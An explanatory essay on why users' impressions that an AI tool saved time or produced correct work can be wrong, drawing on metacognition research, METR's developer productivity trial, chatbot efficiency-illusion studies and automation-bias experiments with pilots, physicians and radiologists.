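# When to distrust your own impression that an AI tool is helping

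## What it means to say that an AI tool helped

People who use AI tools usually form an impression of how much the tools helped. A programmer may think a coding assistant saved an afternoon, or a student may think a chatbot's explanation made a topic clear. These impressions influence which tasks people give to AI and how closely they check the results. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people judge their own thinking and performance, and researchers now study how well people do this when they work with AI. Their experiments show that some of these judgements are badly wrong and others are fairly sound.

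An impression is a user's overall judgement, formed from experience and without a test, of how much a tool helped. It is one kind of first-person evidence, which includes everything a user can report from experience, such as how hard the work felt, whether they enjoyed it, what doubts they had and what errors they noticed. A measurement is a record of an outcome that does not depend on the user's overall judgement, such as a time log or a grade from someone who does not know which work had AI help.

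### Five claims in one remark

An analyst at a housing charity, for example, might have to write a report on rent arrears. She gives an AI assistant her notes and a spreadsheet, asks for a draft, reworks it over two days and sends it to her director. When a colleague asks how it went, she says the assistant helped a lot.

Her answer can contain at least five claims:

- The work felt easier.
- It took less time.
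- The report is correct.
- She understands the matter.
- She is better off for having worked this way.

Only the claim about ease concerns her experience. The claim about time can be checked against a clock, and the claim about correctness depends on whether arrears rose in the districts the report names. Understanding is an ability, which the director could test by asking her questions while the assistant is closed. Whether she is better off may take months to show. Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. She might spend a pleasant two days on a report that ends up with a wrong figure, or come out of a slow, irritating session knowing the subject well.

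Apart from felt ease, each claim also contains a comparison once she offers it as evidence of help. Two days is quick only if the report would otherwise have taken longer. She can check the figures without comparing anything, but to say that the assistant helped her get them right is to say that she would have got more of them wrong alone. The other side of the comparison is the unobserved alternative: what would have happened on the same task without the tool. She never sees it. Having written the report once, she cannot come to it fresh and write it again unaided. So she observes one half of the comparison and imagines the other. (Ease becomes a comparison too, if what she means is "easier than doing it alone".)

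The time a tool saves is the time the task would have taken without it minus the time it took with it, so an error in either figure changes the calculated saving by the same amount. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated both figures for 24 simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising a text. One group of participants predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would require, with and without an AI chatbot. Other participants did the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot, and rated their effort on a seven-point scale.

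| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People overestimated how much time and effort AI would save. They knew roughly how long the tasks would take them alone, but expected them to take far less time with AI than they did. They overestimated the effort saved because they expected unaided work to be harder than it was, though they judged the effort with AI almost exactly. They made these forecasts before doing the tasks, so the forecasts do not directly show how users judge work they have just finished. Someone who has finished and looked at the clock knows how long the work took with AI but still has to imagine doing it without AI, and a two-day report is presumably harder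 to imagine accurately than a two-minute task.

### Judging by cues

Metacognition is the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking, knowledge and performance. Asher Koriat's *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (1997) proposes that people infer how well they have learned something from cues that usually go along with learning, rather than inspecting their learning directly. They often don't notice that they are inferring anything. Koriat's explanation is known as the cue-utilisation account.

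Koriat's participants memorised pairs of words and estimated, after studying each pair, how likely they were to recall it later. He distinguished three kinds of cue for these estimates. Intrinsic cues lie in the material, such as how closely the two words are related. Extrinsic cues lie in the conditions of study, such as how often a pair appears. Mnemonic cues are internal experiences, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. In four experiments, the difficulty of the pairs affected people's estimates about as much as it affected their recall, but repetition and longer viewing times improved recall more than people allowed for. In an earlier experiment that Koriat describes, participants studied unrelated word pairs until they had recalled each one eight times, and related pairs only until they had recalled each one twice. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, though they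 had expected the opposite.

On this account, a self-judgement is as good as the correlation between the cue and the outcome. For each claim inside "it helped", we can therefore ask which cue the user is likely to be relying on and whether it tracks what the claim is about. Findings from word lists may not carry over to office work, so applying the account to AI tools needs separate evidence, and there is some for effort and time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did similar short tasks either alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot lowered felt effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but completion times did not differ overall. Across the experiment, effort and time were only weakly correlated, at 0.26 (where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step). Participants who pasted the task instructions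 into the chatbot instead of writing their own prompt felt even less effort but were no faster.

So ease is a poor guide to speed, at least on small tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time, which fits their results, though they did not test it. People can also misjudge how AI affects their speed on larger tasks. In a trial by the research organisation METR, software developers expected AI to speed them up but worked 19% slower with it.

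A related cue is fluency, the ease with which something is read or thought, which people often mistake for truth or understanding. This is a particular risk with chatbots, because they can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. Claims about correctness are also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. Claims about understanding are vulnerable to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain.

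### Reports about causes

Saying that a tool helped also means naming it as a cause, and people can be bad at identifying the causes of their own reactions. In a classic study from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

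Another of their studies more closely resembles judging an AI tool. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Only some copies included a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it increased the emotional impact of the extract. But students with and without the description rated the impact within a tenth of a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Each reader had seen one version and was guessing at the other, just as the analyst guesses at the report she would have written alone. Students whose copies lacked the description predicted much the same effect for it, so reading it seems to have given the others no special knowledge of its effect.

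Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own reactions, they rely on theories about what would plausibly cause such reactions rather than observing the actual causes. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. An AI assistant is a very noticeable and plausible cause of a productive day, so users will tend to credit it when it made the difference, and probably also when the task was easy.

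Memory is not a reliable source for the missing comparison. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants wrote essays against their own opinions, which changed those opinions. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the participants reported their new opinions as their old ones. A user who compares working with AI to how she used to work may be relying on a similarly revised memory, though the experiment was about opinions, not working habits.

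Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what had influenced them. Their studies therefore show that such errors happen and can be large, but not how common they are in everyday life. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge when people chose between options with several attributes. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, which differed on nine attributes such as size or traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in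 two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, did worse than the participant. But accuracy varied widely between participants, and those who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different questions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes a similar point about the stockings study, arguing that it tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from introspecting on the deciding itself. The analyst can probably say with some accuracy that she kept the assistant's draft for its structure and cared less about its tone. Introspection gives her much less to go on when she judges whether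 the draft made the report better than her own would have been, because that is a causal question about a report that does not exist.

### Reports about experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even claims about how something felt, such as the claim that the work felt easier. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully.

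In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a person stares at a point ahead, holds a playing card at arm's length just outside their field of view, and moves it slowly towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card must come before they can tell a jack from a queen. They thought they saw a wide area in sharp detail, but precise vision covers only one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel suspects that the mistake persists because people look straight at whatever part of the scene they are wondering about, and so always find it clear. He also thinks people are so confident about their inner lives because nobody is in a position to correct them. He grants that some things are hard to get wrong, such as a vivid pain or the redness of a bright object in plain view.

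The philosopher Tim Bayne takes up that concession in *Introspective Insecurity*. Schwitzgebel complains that judging introspection only by its easy cases skews the verdict, and Bayne replies that judging it only by the hard ones does too. Bayne also points out that the card demonstration itself depends on introspection, because it works by people trusting what they notice while the card is moving ("I can't make this out") over their earlier general belief. He concludes that a direct judgement about a present experience deserves more trust than a general belief about one's experience built up over time.

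This seems the better guide for the analyst. If she notices while working that she is bored or straining to follow the assistant's argument, there is little reason to doubt her. If she says at the end of a month that AI makes her work less tiring, she is summarizing many such moments, most of which she has forgotten, so a note made at the time is better evidence even about her own feelings.

### Ways of being wrong

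A judgement can be unreliable in different ways, and whether it is still useful depends on the kind of error. Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same ten answers from an assistant, six of which are right, and write down how likely each answer is to be right.

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% for five, 70% for one | 70% for all four | 80% | 60% |
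| Ben | 60% for all six | 60% for all four | 60% | 60% |

Calibration is how closely people's average confidence matches how often they are right. Ben's is perfect, while Ana is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Ben has none because he gives every answer the same rating. Ana's is good. She can catch all four errors by rechecking only the five answers she rated at 70%, whereas Ben can't tell from his ratings which answers to recheck first.

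Suppose Ana repeats the exercise with four more sets of answers, and her average confidence exceeds the share of right answers by 20, 18, 22, 21 and 19 points. She has a bias, an error in a constant direction, of 20 points. Once she knows this, she can subtract it and be within two points every time. Cem does the same exercise, and his gaps are 45, −5, 30, 0 and 30 points. His bias is also 20 points, but his main problem is noise, the scatter around the bias. Subtracting 20 still leaves him wrong by as much as 25 points on a given set, and he can't predict the direction.

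Practice can improve one of these qualities while damaging another. As Koriat's participants studied the same list repeatedly, they became underconfident, which made their calibration worse. But their discrimination improved, apparently because they judged which pairs they would remember less by how hard the words looked and more by how easily the answers came to mind. Experience with an AI tool therefore doesn't necessarily make impressions of it more accurate in general. In one experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with a chatbot and others do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot were afterwards more inclined to believe that it saved time on easy tasks, although it actually slowed people down on those tasks.

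### Satisfied without saving much time

"It helped" can mean that someone was satisfied with a tool or that it saved them time, and a survey at the American bank BNY Mellon gives some idea of how much the two can differ in ordinary work. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,898 of the bank's engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Among the engineers, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but around 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour a week.

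Satisfied engineers often did not report large time savings. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so one answer accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while over 100 reported saving more than two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. A manager who used the satisfaction score to measure time saved would be badly misled.

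The engineers estimated their own savings, because Chen and colleagues could not get reliable usage data for everyone. The survey therefore compares one impression with another, and the true savings could be larger or smaller than the engineers believed. Engineers could also skip the Copilot questions, so those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers suggest why someone might value a tool that saves little time. Some felt more self-sufficient because they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search programming forums. Others talked about frustration, which the tool could reduce or increase; one had to ask the same question four or five times to get a correct answer. They also mentioned the speed and quality of finished work and the burden on colleagues who review the code. Several worried that junior developers would accept code that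 works without learning why it works. Some valued having written the code themselves, partly because the person who wrote it knows where to look if it later fails in use.

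## Checking the impression that the tool saves time

The engineers at BNY Mellon estimated their own time savings, and the bank had no record to compare the estimates with. To check an impression of speed, someone has to time similar work with and without the tool, then ask the people who did it how much time they think they saved. When METR did this with experienced software developers in 2025, the developers believed AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

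### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers noted how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

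The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. At the end they estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial. The table shows what these estimates and predictions imply for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
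| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or contributions to a project, and AI can raise those numbers without anyone getting more done.

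To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast). AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 0.19, a 19% slowdown. They included the forecast because it is a good guide to a task's difficulty, and the AI group had, by chance, received slightly harder tasks. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

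With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, and about a quarter of the developers seem to have worked faster with AI. It is much more certain that the developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if AI added only 2% to the time, their belief that it had saved 20% would still be wrong by 22 percentage points.

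The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, which were far weaker than today's. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers like those in the study by early 2026, but it could not tell from its follow-up by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The gap between believed and measured time savings may outlast the slowdown, because a tool can improve without its users getting any better at judging how much time it saves.

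### Accurate records and a wrong comparison

The 19% slowdown comes from the developers' own notes of their hours on each task. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the notes on the same tasks. So the developers recorded their hours well but went wrong when they made an overall comparison at the end.

Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who knows it took 119 minutes, but believes AI saved 20%, must think it would have taken 119 ÷ 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without AI. That is almost 50% longer than it really would have taken. A developer could also reach the same wrong answer by knowing that such tasks take 100 minutes without AI and misremembering the time with AI as 80. METR's exit survey can't distinguish these errors, because developers gave a single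 number covering all their tasks, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made them half as fast.

The developers would have had trouble spotting the slowdown even if they had checked their notes. They did about 15 tasks each on average, some with AI and some without, and the tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours. A 19% effect is hard to see in so few tasks of such different lengths, given that even the estimate from all 246 tasks was quite uncertain. Ordinary users have even less evidence, since few of them time their work or choose at random whether to use the tool.

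The developers' other judgements about time were fairly good. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer. They also had some idea of where AI would do better. It did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. They resemble Ana from the earlier example, who was too confident overall but could tell her stronger answers from her weaker ones.

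People can also underestimate the time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, in which freelance programmers built a basic web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The paper attributes the difference between the trials to task complexity. That is plausible, but METR's developers also knew their projects intimately and had to meet strict standards, while the freelancers only had to pass a set of automatic tests they could see. Whatever the reason, a user who reduced every estimate of time saved by the same amount would sometimes make the error worse.

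There is some evidence that impressions of coding assistants tend to be more favorable than measurements. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on these tools, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found that opinion-based results were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included substantially more neutral and negative ones. The studies they reviewed measured productivity in 187 different ways, on different people and tasks, so we can't use this pattern to estimate how far any individual's impression is from the truth. To do that, researchers need both the impression and the measurement from the same people, and METR knows of no study of AI and productivity, other than its own trial, that has compared the two on the same scale.

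### Expectations about small tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues studied a related mistake on much smaller tasks. People expected a chatbot to save them almost a minute on a task, but it saved only a few seconds.

The paper reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The time saved differed greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The table below lists the tasks where the chatbot made a clear difference between people randomly assigned to work with it and those assigned to work without it.

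| Task | Seconds saved with AI |
|---|---|
| Writing a five-sentence product review | 89 |
| Rewriting a longer text more clearly | 81 |
| Finding five other words for "enjoy" | 57 |
| Summarising a 200-word article | 37 |
| Adding seven numbers | 31 |
| Summarising a 50-word article | 23 |
| Judging a long version of the trolley problem | −22 |
| Naming an Olympic medallist | −31 |
| Naming the colour that white and black make | −35 |
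| Naming the colour that six colours make | −41 |

People with the chatbot lost time when they could have answered from memory faster than they could type the question. On the easier half of the tasks, people working alone took 60 seconds and people with the chatbot took 70. Yet when other participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, they used it on 38% of the easy tasks. More than a fifth used it to work out what day it would be two days after Monday, although almost nobody in a separate group had said they would.

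The optimism seems specific to AI. When Yu and colleagues asked people to imagine help from another participant described as highly intelligent, people expected to save only about 11 seconds.

However, most of these are forecasts, and someone who had just spent 90 seconds getting a synonym from a chatbot might well notice the delay. The experiment described earlier, in which some people first did two tasks with the chatbot, came closest to testing this. That experience made the mistake somewhat worse. It raised their opinion of the chatbot's speed by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and they chose the chatbot for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone. But both groups still tended to agree that working alone was faster on the easy tasks.

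The same team's companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, reports a very similar error among 1,237 people, who again forecast their times accurately without AI but not with it. This should not count as independent confirmation, because the team used the same design and recruitment platform, almost the same tasks and the same model, GPT-4o. The paper also reports that people who used AI more often in daily life were no better or worse at forecasting. So neither a brief trial nor regular use seems to correct the expectation, at least on tasks like these.

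The effect of pasting the instructions into the chatbot is best treated as unknown, because the two papers report conflicting results. In the companion paper, pasting reduced effort but not time. In the larger paper, it cut the time from 102 seconds to 66 but made no clear difference to effort.

### Why slower work can feel faster

Yu and colleagues suggested one possible explanation, that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues thought it unlikely that so many kept using it only because they had misjudged its effect on their speed. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, AI clearly reduced felt effort on 17 of the 24 tasks but saved time on only six.

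There is also weak evidence that thinking about effort affects judgements of time. Half of the participants who made forecasts estimated effort before time, and they expected unaided work to take about nine seconds longer than those who estimated time first. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because people overestimated how hard they would find the tasks alone yet forecast the time alone quite accurately. That is odd if they were inferring time from effort.

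The link between AI and ease appeared only when researchers assigned people to use the chatbot. When people could choose, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale), possibly because they turned to AI for tasks they found harder. To test whether ease makes work seem faster, researchers would have to change how hard the work feels while keeping its duration the same, and none of these studies did that.

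Another explanation is that people leave the work of using AI out of their estimates. On the small tasks, writing prompts took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had expected the entire task to take with AI. Reading and using the response took another 37.6 seconds. In an extreme example from the companion paper, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic puzzle, but using it added almost two minutes because the chatbot gave long answers that were hard to follow.

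METR's screen recordings show how the developers spent their time on longer tasks. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it, or roughly 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of their reviewing produced nothing they used. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and solving it by hand.

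The developers may have remembered the AI producing a page of code in seconds and forgotten a dozen short waits and corrections, but this is a guess, because nobody asked them which activities they had included in their estimates. The problem may have grown since then, because newer AI agents can work alone for several minutes at a time. METR found that developers who did something else in the meantime had difficulty saying how long a task had taken. These users may not know how long a task took with the AI or how long it would have taken without it.

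People may also believe that AI saved them time because they expected it to. Researchers have tested the influence of expectations by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was none. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some people that an AI would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them, then gave everyone the same puzzles. In an experiment with 255 people, those who thought the system was responding to their errors rated their performance higher than people who were not told an AI was helping, but their error rate did not differ significantly. Telling people that the system read their pulse and facial expressions had no clear effect on ratings in that experiment, but it did raise them in another, where 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI.

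In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 participants how much an AI would affect their speed, and asked again after the task. The participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and the researchers told them that an AI was adjusting the pace during half of the trials. On a scale where 50 meant no difference and 100 meant faster with the AI, their average rating was 62 beforehand and 55 afterwards. It made no clear difference whether the researchers had said that the AI helped earlier users or made them worse. The participants did react faster when they thought the AI was on, but only by 7 milliseconds out of about 600.

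These older experiments show that people can keep expecting a tool to help even after using one that does nothing. Their optimism can also fade, as participants in the letter task lost more than half of theirs in under an hour. METR's developers lost very little over many hours of work. They forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Perhaps a real tool that sometimes succeeds gives people more reason to keep believing. The outside experts had done none of the tasks but were just as confident that AI would help, which suggests that the developers' final answers were strongly influenced by a general belief about AI. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this of people explaining their own productivity.

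All three explanations could be true at once. Expectation most directly explains why the developers gave similar answers before and after, while forgetting prompts and waits better fits the forecasts for small tasks.

### Doing things faster and doing more of value

People can judge their speed accurately and still misjudge what they gained, because AI also changes which tasks they choose to do. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and doctoral students. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked three questions about how much more useful respondents' work had become to them, their team or their managers, such as how many copies of themselves, without access to AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to these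 three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

A calculation by METR shows how AI can increase the speed of work much more than its value. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends four of them using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other 36 hours are the same as before. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher is working 3.9 times as fast. But no researcher would have spent three weeks on that website. If the website matters little to the project, the week's work is worth hardly more than before, and it might be worth less if those four hours would otherwise have gone into an important experiment.

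In cases like this, the impression of saving time is accurate for the task but is weak evidence of time saved over the week. The analyst at the housing charity could truthfully say that the assistant made 20 charts in the time she needs to make one, but to know whether that helped, she would have to ask how many charts the report needed.

METR treats its own survey figures with caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, many other respondents came from its staff's networks, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. Answers to two of the value questions should have matched but didn't. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. METR was able to review the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

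The respondents' memories of the previous year raise further doubt. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in METR's trial had a similar impression of their speed at that time. They believed AI saved them 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but the trial found that they took 19% longer with AI, which made them 0.84 times as fast. The respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but their recollections don't confirm it.

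METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR lists several possible reasons. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or too pessimistic. They may also do work that suits AI less well, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it excels. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff are closer to the truth, but it can't tell without measuring their output. If knowing about the trial did lower their estimates, then those estimates depended partly on what staff had read about AI and not only on their own experience of using it, which would be a problem for the survey even if the staff were right.

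### When to believe a felt saving

The impression that an AI tool saved time is suspect when the task was short. If someone could have done the task in a minute without it, opening a chatbot, explaining the problem and reading the reply can easily take longer, even if it feels effortless.

Familiar work is another warning sign. AI slowed METR's developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those they could complete from memory. The evidence is only moderate, because METR collected these ratings for about half of the tasks, but the developers' comments are consistent with it. One said that an AI agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. Another, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

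That last estimate also shows the difficulty of judging time saved on unfamiliar work, where AI is most likely to help but people know least about how long they would have needed alone. The developer was probably right that AI saved time, but the three-hour figure may still be far off. Knowing the unaided work well doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either, since METR's developers did 110 tasks without AI during the study and still misjudged the difference.

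The number of attempts is a better clue to whether the tool saved time than how quickly the final answer arrived. A user who rewrote the prompt four times, threw away most of the output and corrected the rest has done work that is easy to forget when adding up the time spent. The impression of saving time is more believable when the tool produced a lot of material that would have been slow to write and the user could check it quickly. This was true for the freelancers who used Copilot, whose code either passed the automatic tests or failed them. It was also true, on a smaller scale, for the people who had the chatbot write a product review.

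Comparisons between tasks are more trustworthy than general statements about AI. The developers in METR's study were wrong that AI saved them time overall, but it did best on the tasks where they expected the most from it. If a user says that the assistant is much more useful for drafting letters than for checking budgets, that is worth acting on, even if the user doesn't know how long either takes.

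The size of the saving matters too. A felt saving of 20% could disappear or turn into a loss under an error as large as the one in METR's trial. But if a job took 20 minutes with the tool and the user thinks it would have taken three hours by hand, an overestimate as large as the developers' in that trial would mean that the job would still have taken about two hours by hand.

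## Checking the impression that the assisted work is correct

Finishing a job in 20 minutes instead of two hours saves time only if the result is right. If the director of the housing charity finds a wrong figure in the arrears report, the analyst may need the rest of the day to trace and fix it. If nobody finds it, the charity may send its advisers to the wrong district. The analyst thinks the report is correct because she read the assistant's draft and fixed the mistakes she saw. But she may have missed others, and people who work with automated aids can miss a lot.

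### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, as the analyst does if she keeps a wrong figure from the draft. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out, as she does if the assistant leaves out the one district where arrears doubled and she doesn't notice. Omissions are hard to catch by rereading, since every sentence in the draft may be true.

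The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied these errors in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring in aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The students who had only the instruments did better, and the students with the computer did not come close to matching their response rates, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

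*Automation*, an account of the same research, compared how people handled identical events with and without the computer's help. The computer modestly improved their performance when it made no error. But when it failed to report a problem, people were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the computer, so general carelessness could not explain the omissions.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains such errors through attention. It reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People then attend to the manual tasks and neglect what the machine seems to be handling. They may never look at the information that would reveal an error, or may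 look at it without taking it in. This is partly reasonable, because a tool that needed as much attention as the unaided task would save no effort. But the analyst will probably give least attention to the figures she has handed over to the tool and not worked out herself.

A recent trial with doctors shows how much wrong advice from a language model can matter. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the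 physicians. Graders who did not know which advice each physician had received then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the other three, physicians given wrong recommendations scored about 28 points lower on those. Because the trial had no group without AI, we can't tell how much of the difference came from bad advice misleading physicians and how much from their lacking good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct recommendations greatly improved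 diagnoses, while incorrect ones made them significantly less accurate than the baseline.

Expertise only partly protects users from an AI tool's errors. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The system was a simulation with a high error rate, so these figures are little guide to how often radiologists go wrong in a real clinic. But a user who relaxes after finding an assistant's first ten answers correct is in much the same position as those radiologists.

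### An unnoticed error looks like a success

Automation bias makes the work worse, and it also distorts the user's opinion of the tool. Every error she misses goes into her memory as a right answer. Suppose the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the user notices a share *d* of its errors. The answers that seem right to her are the ones that really are right plus the errors she missed:

apparent accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) = 1 − (1 − *a*)*d*

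The table applies this to 100 answers from each of two tools. Tool A is 80% accurate and the user notices 40% of its errors. Tool B is 70% accurate and the user notices 20% of its errors.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 70 |
| Errors the user notices | 8 | 6 |
| Errors the user misses | 12 | 24 |
| Answers that seem right | 92 | 94 |
| Right answers after the user's corrections | 88 | 76 |

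Tool B seems slightly better, although it makes 50% more errors. If the user correctly fixes every error she notices, she will think all the answers in her finished work are right, but 88% will be right with tool A and 76% with tool B.

The share of errors a user notices depends on the tool as well as the user. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A tool whose errors are buried in long calculations will therefore tend to look better than an equally accurate tool whose errors are obvious. The share can also change over time. If the user of tool A becomes less careful and notices only 20% of its errors, its apparent accuracy will rise from 92% to 96%, and she may conclude that an update improved it.

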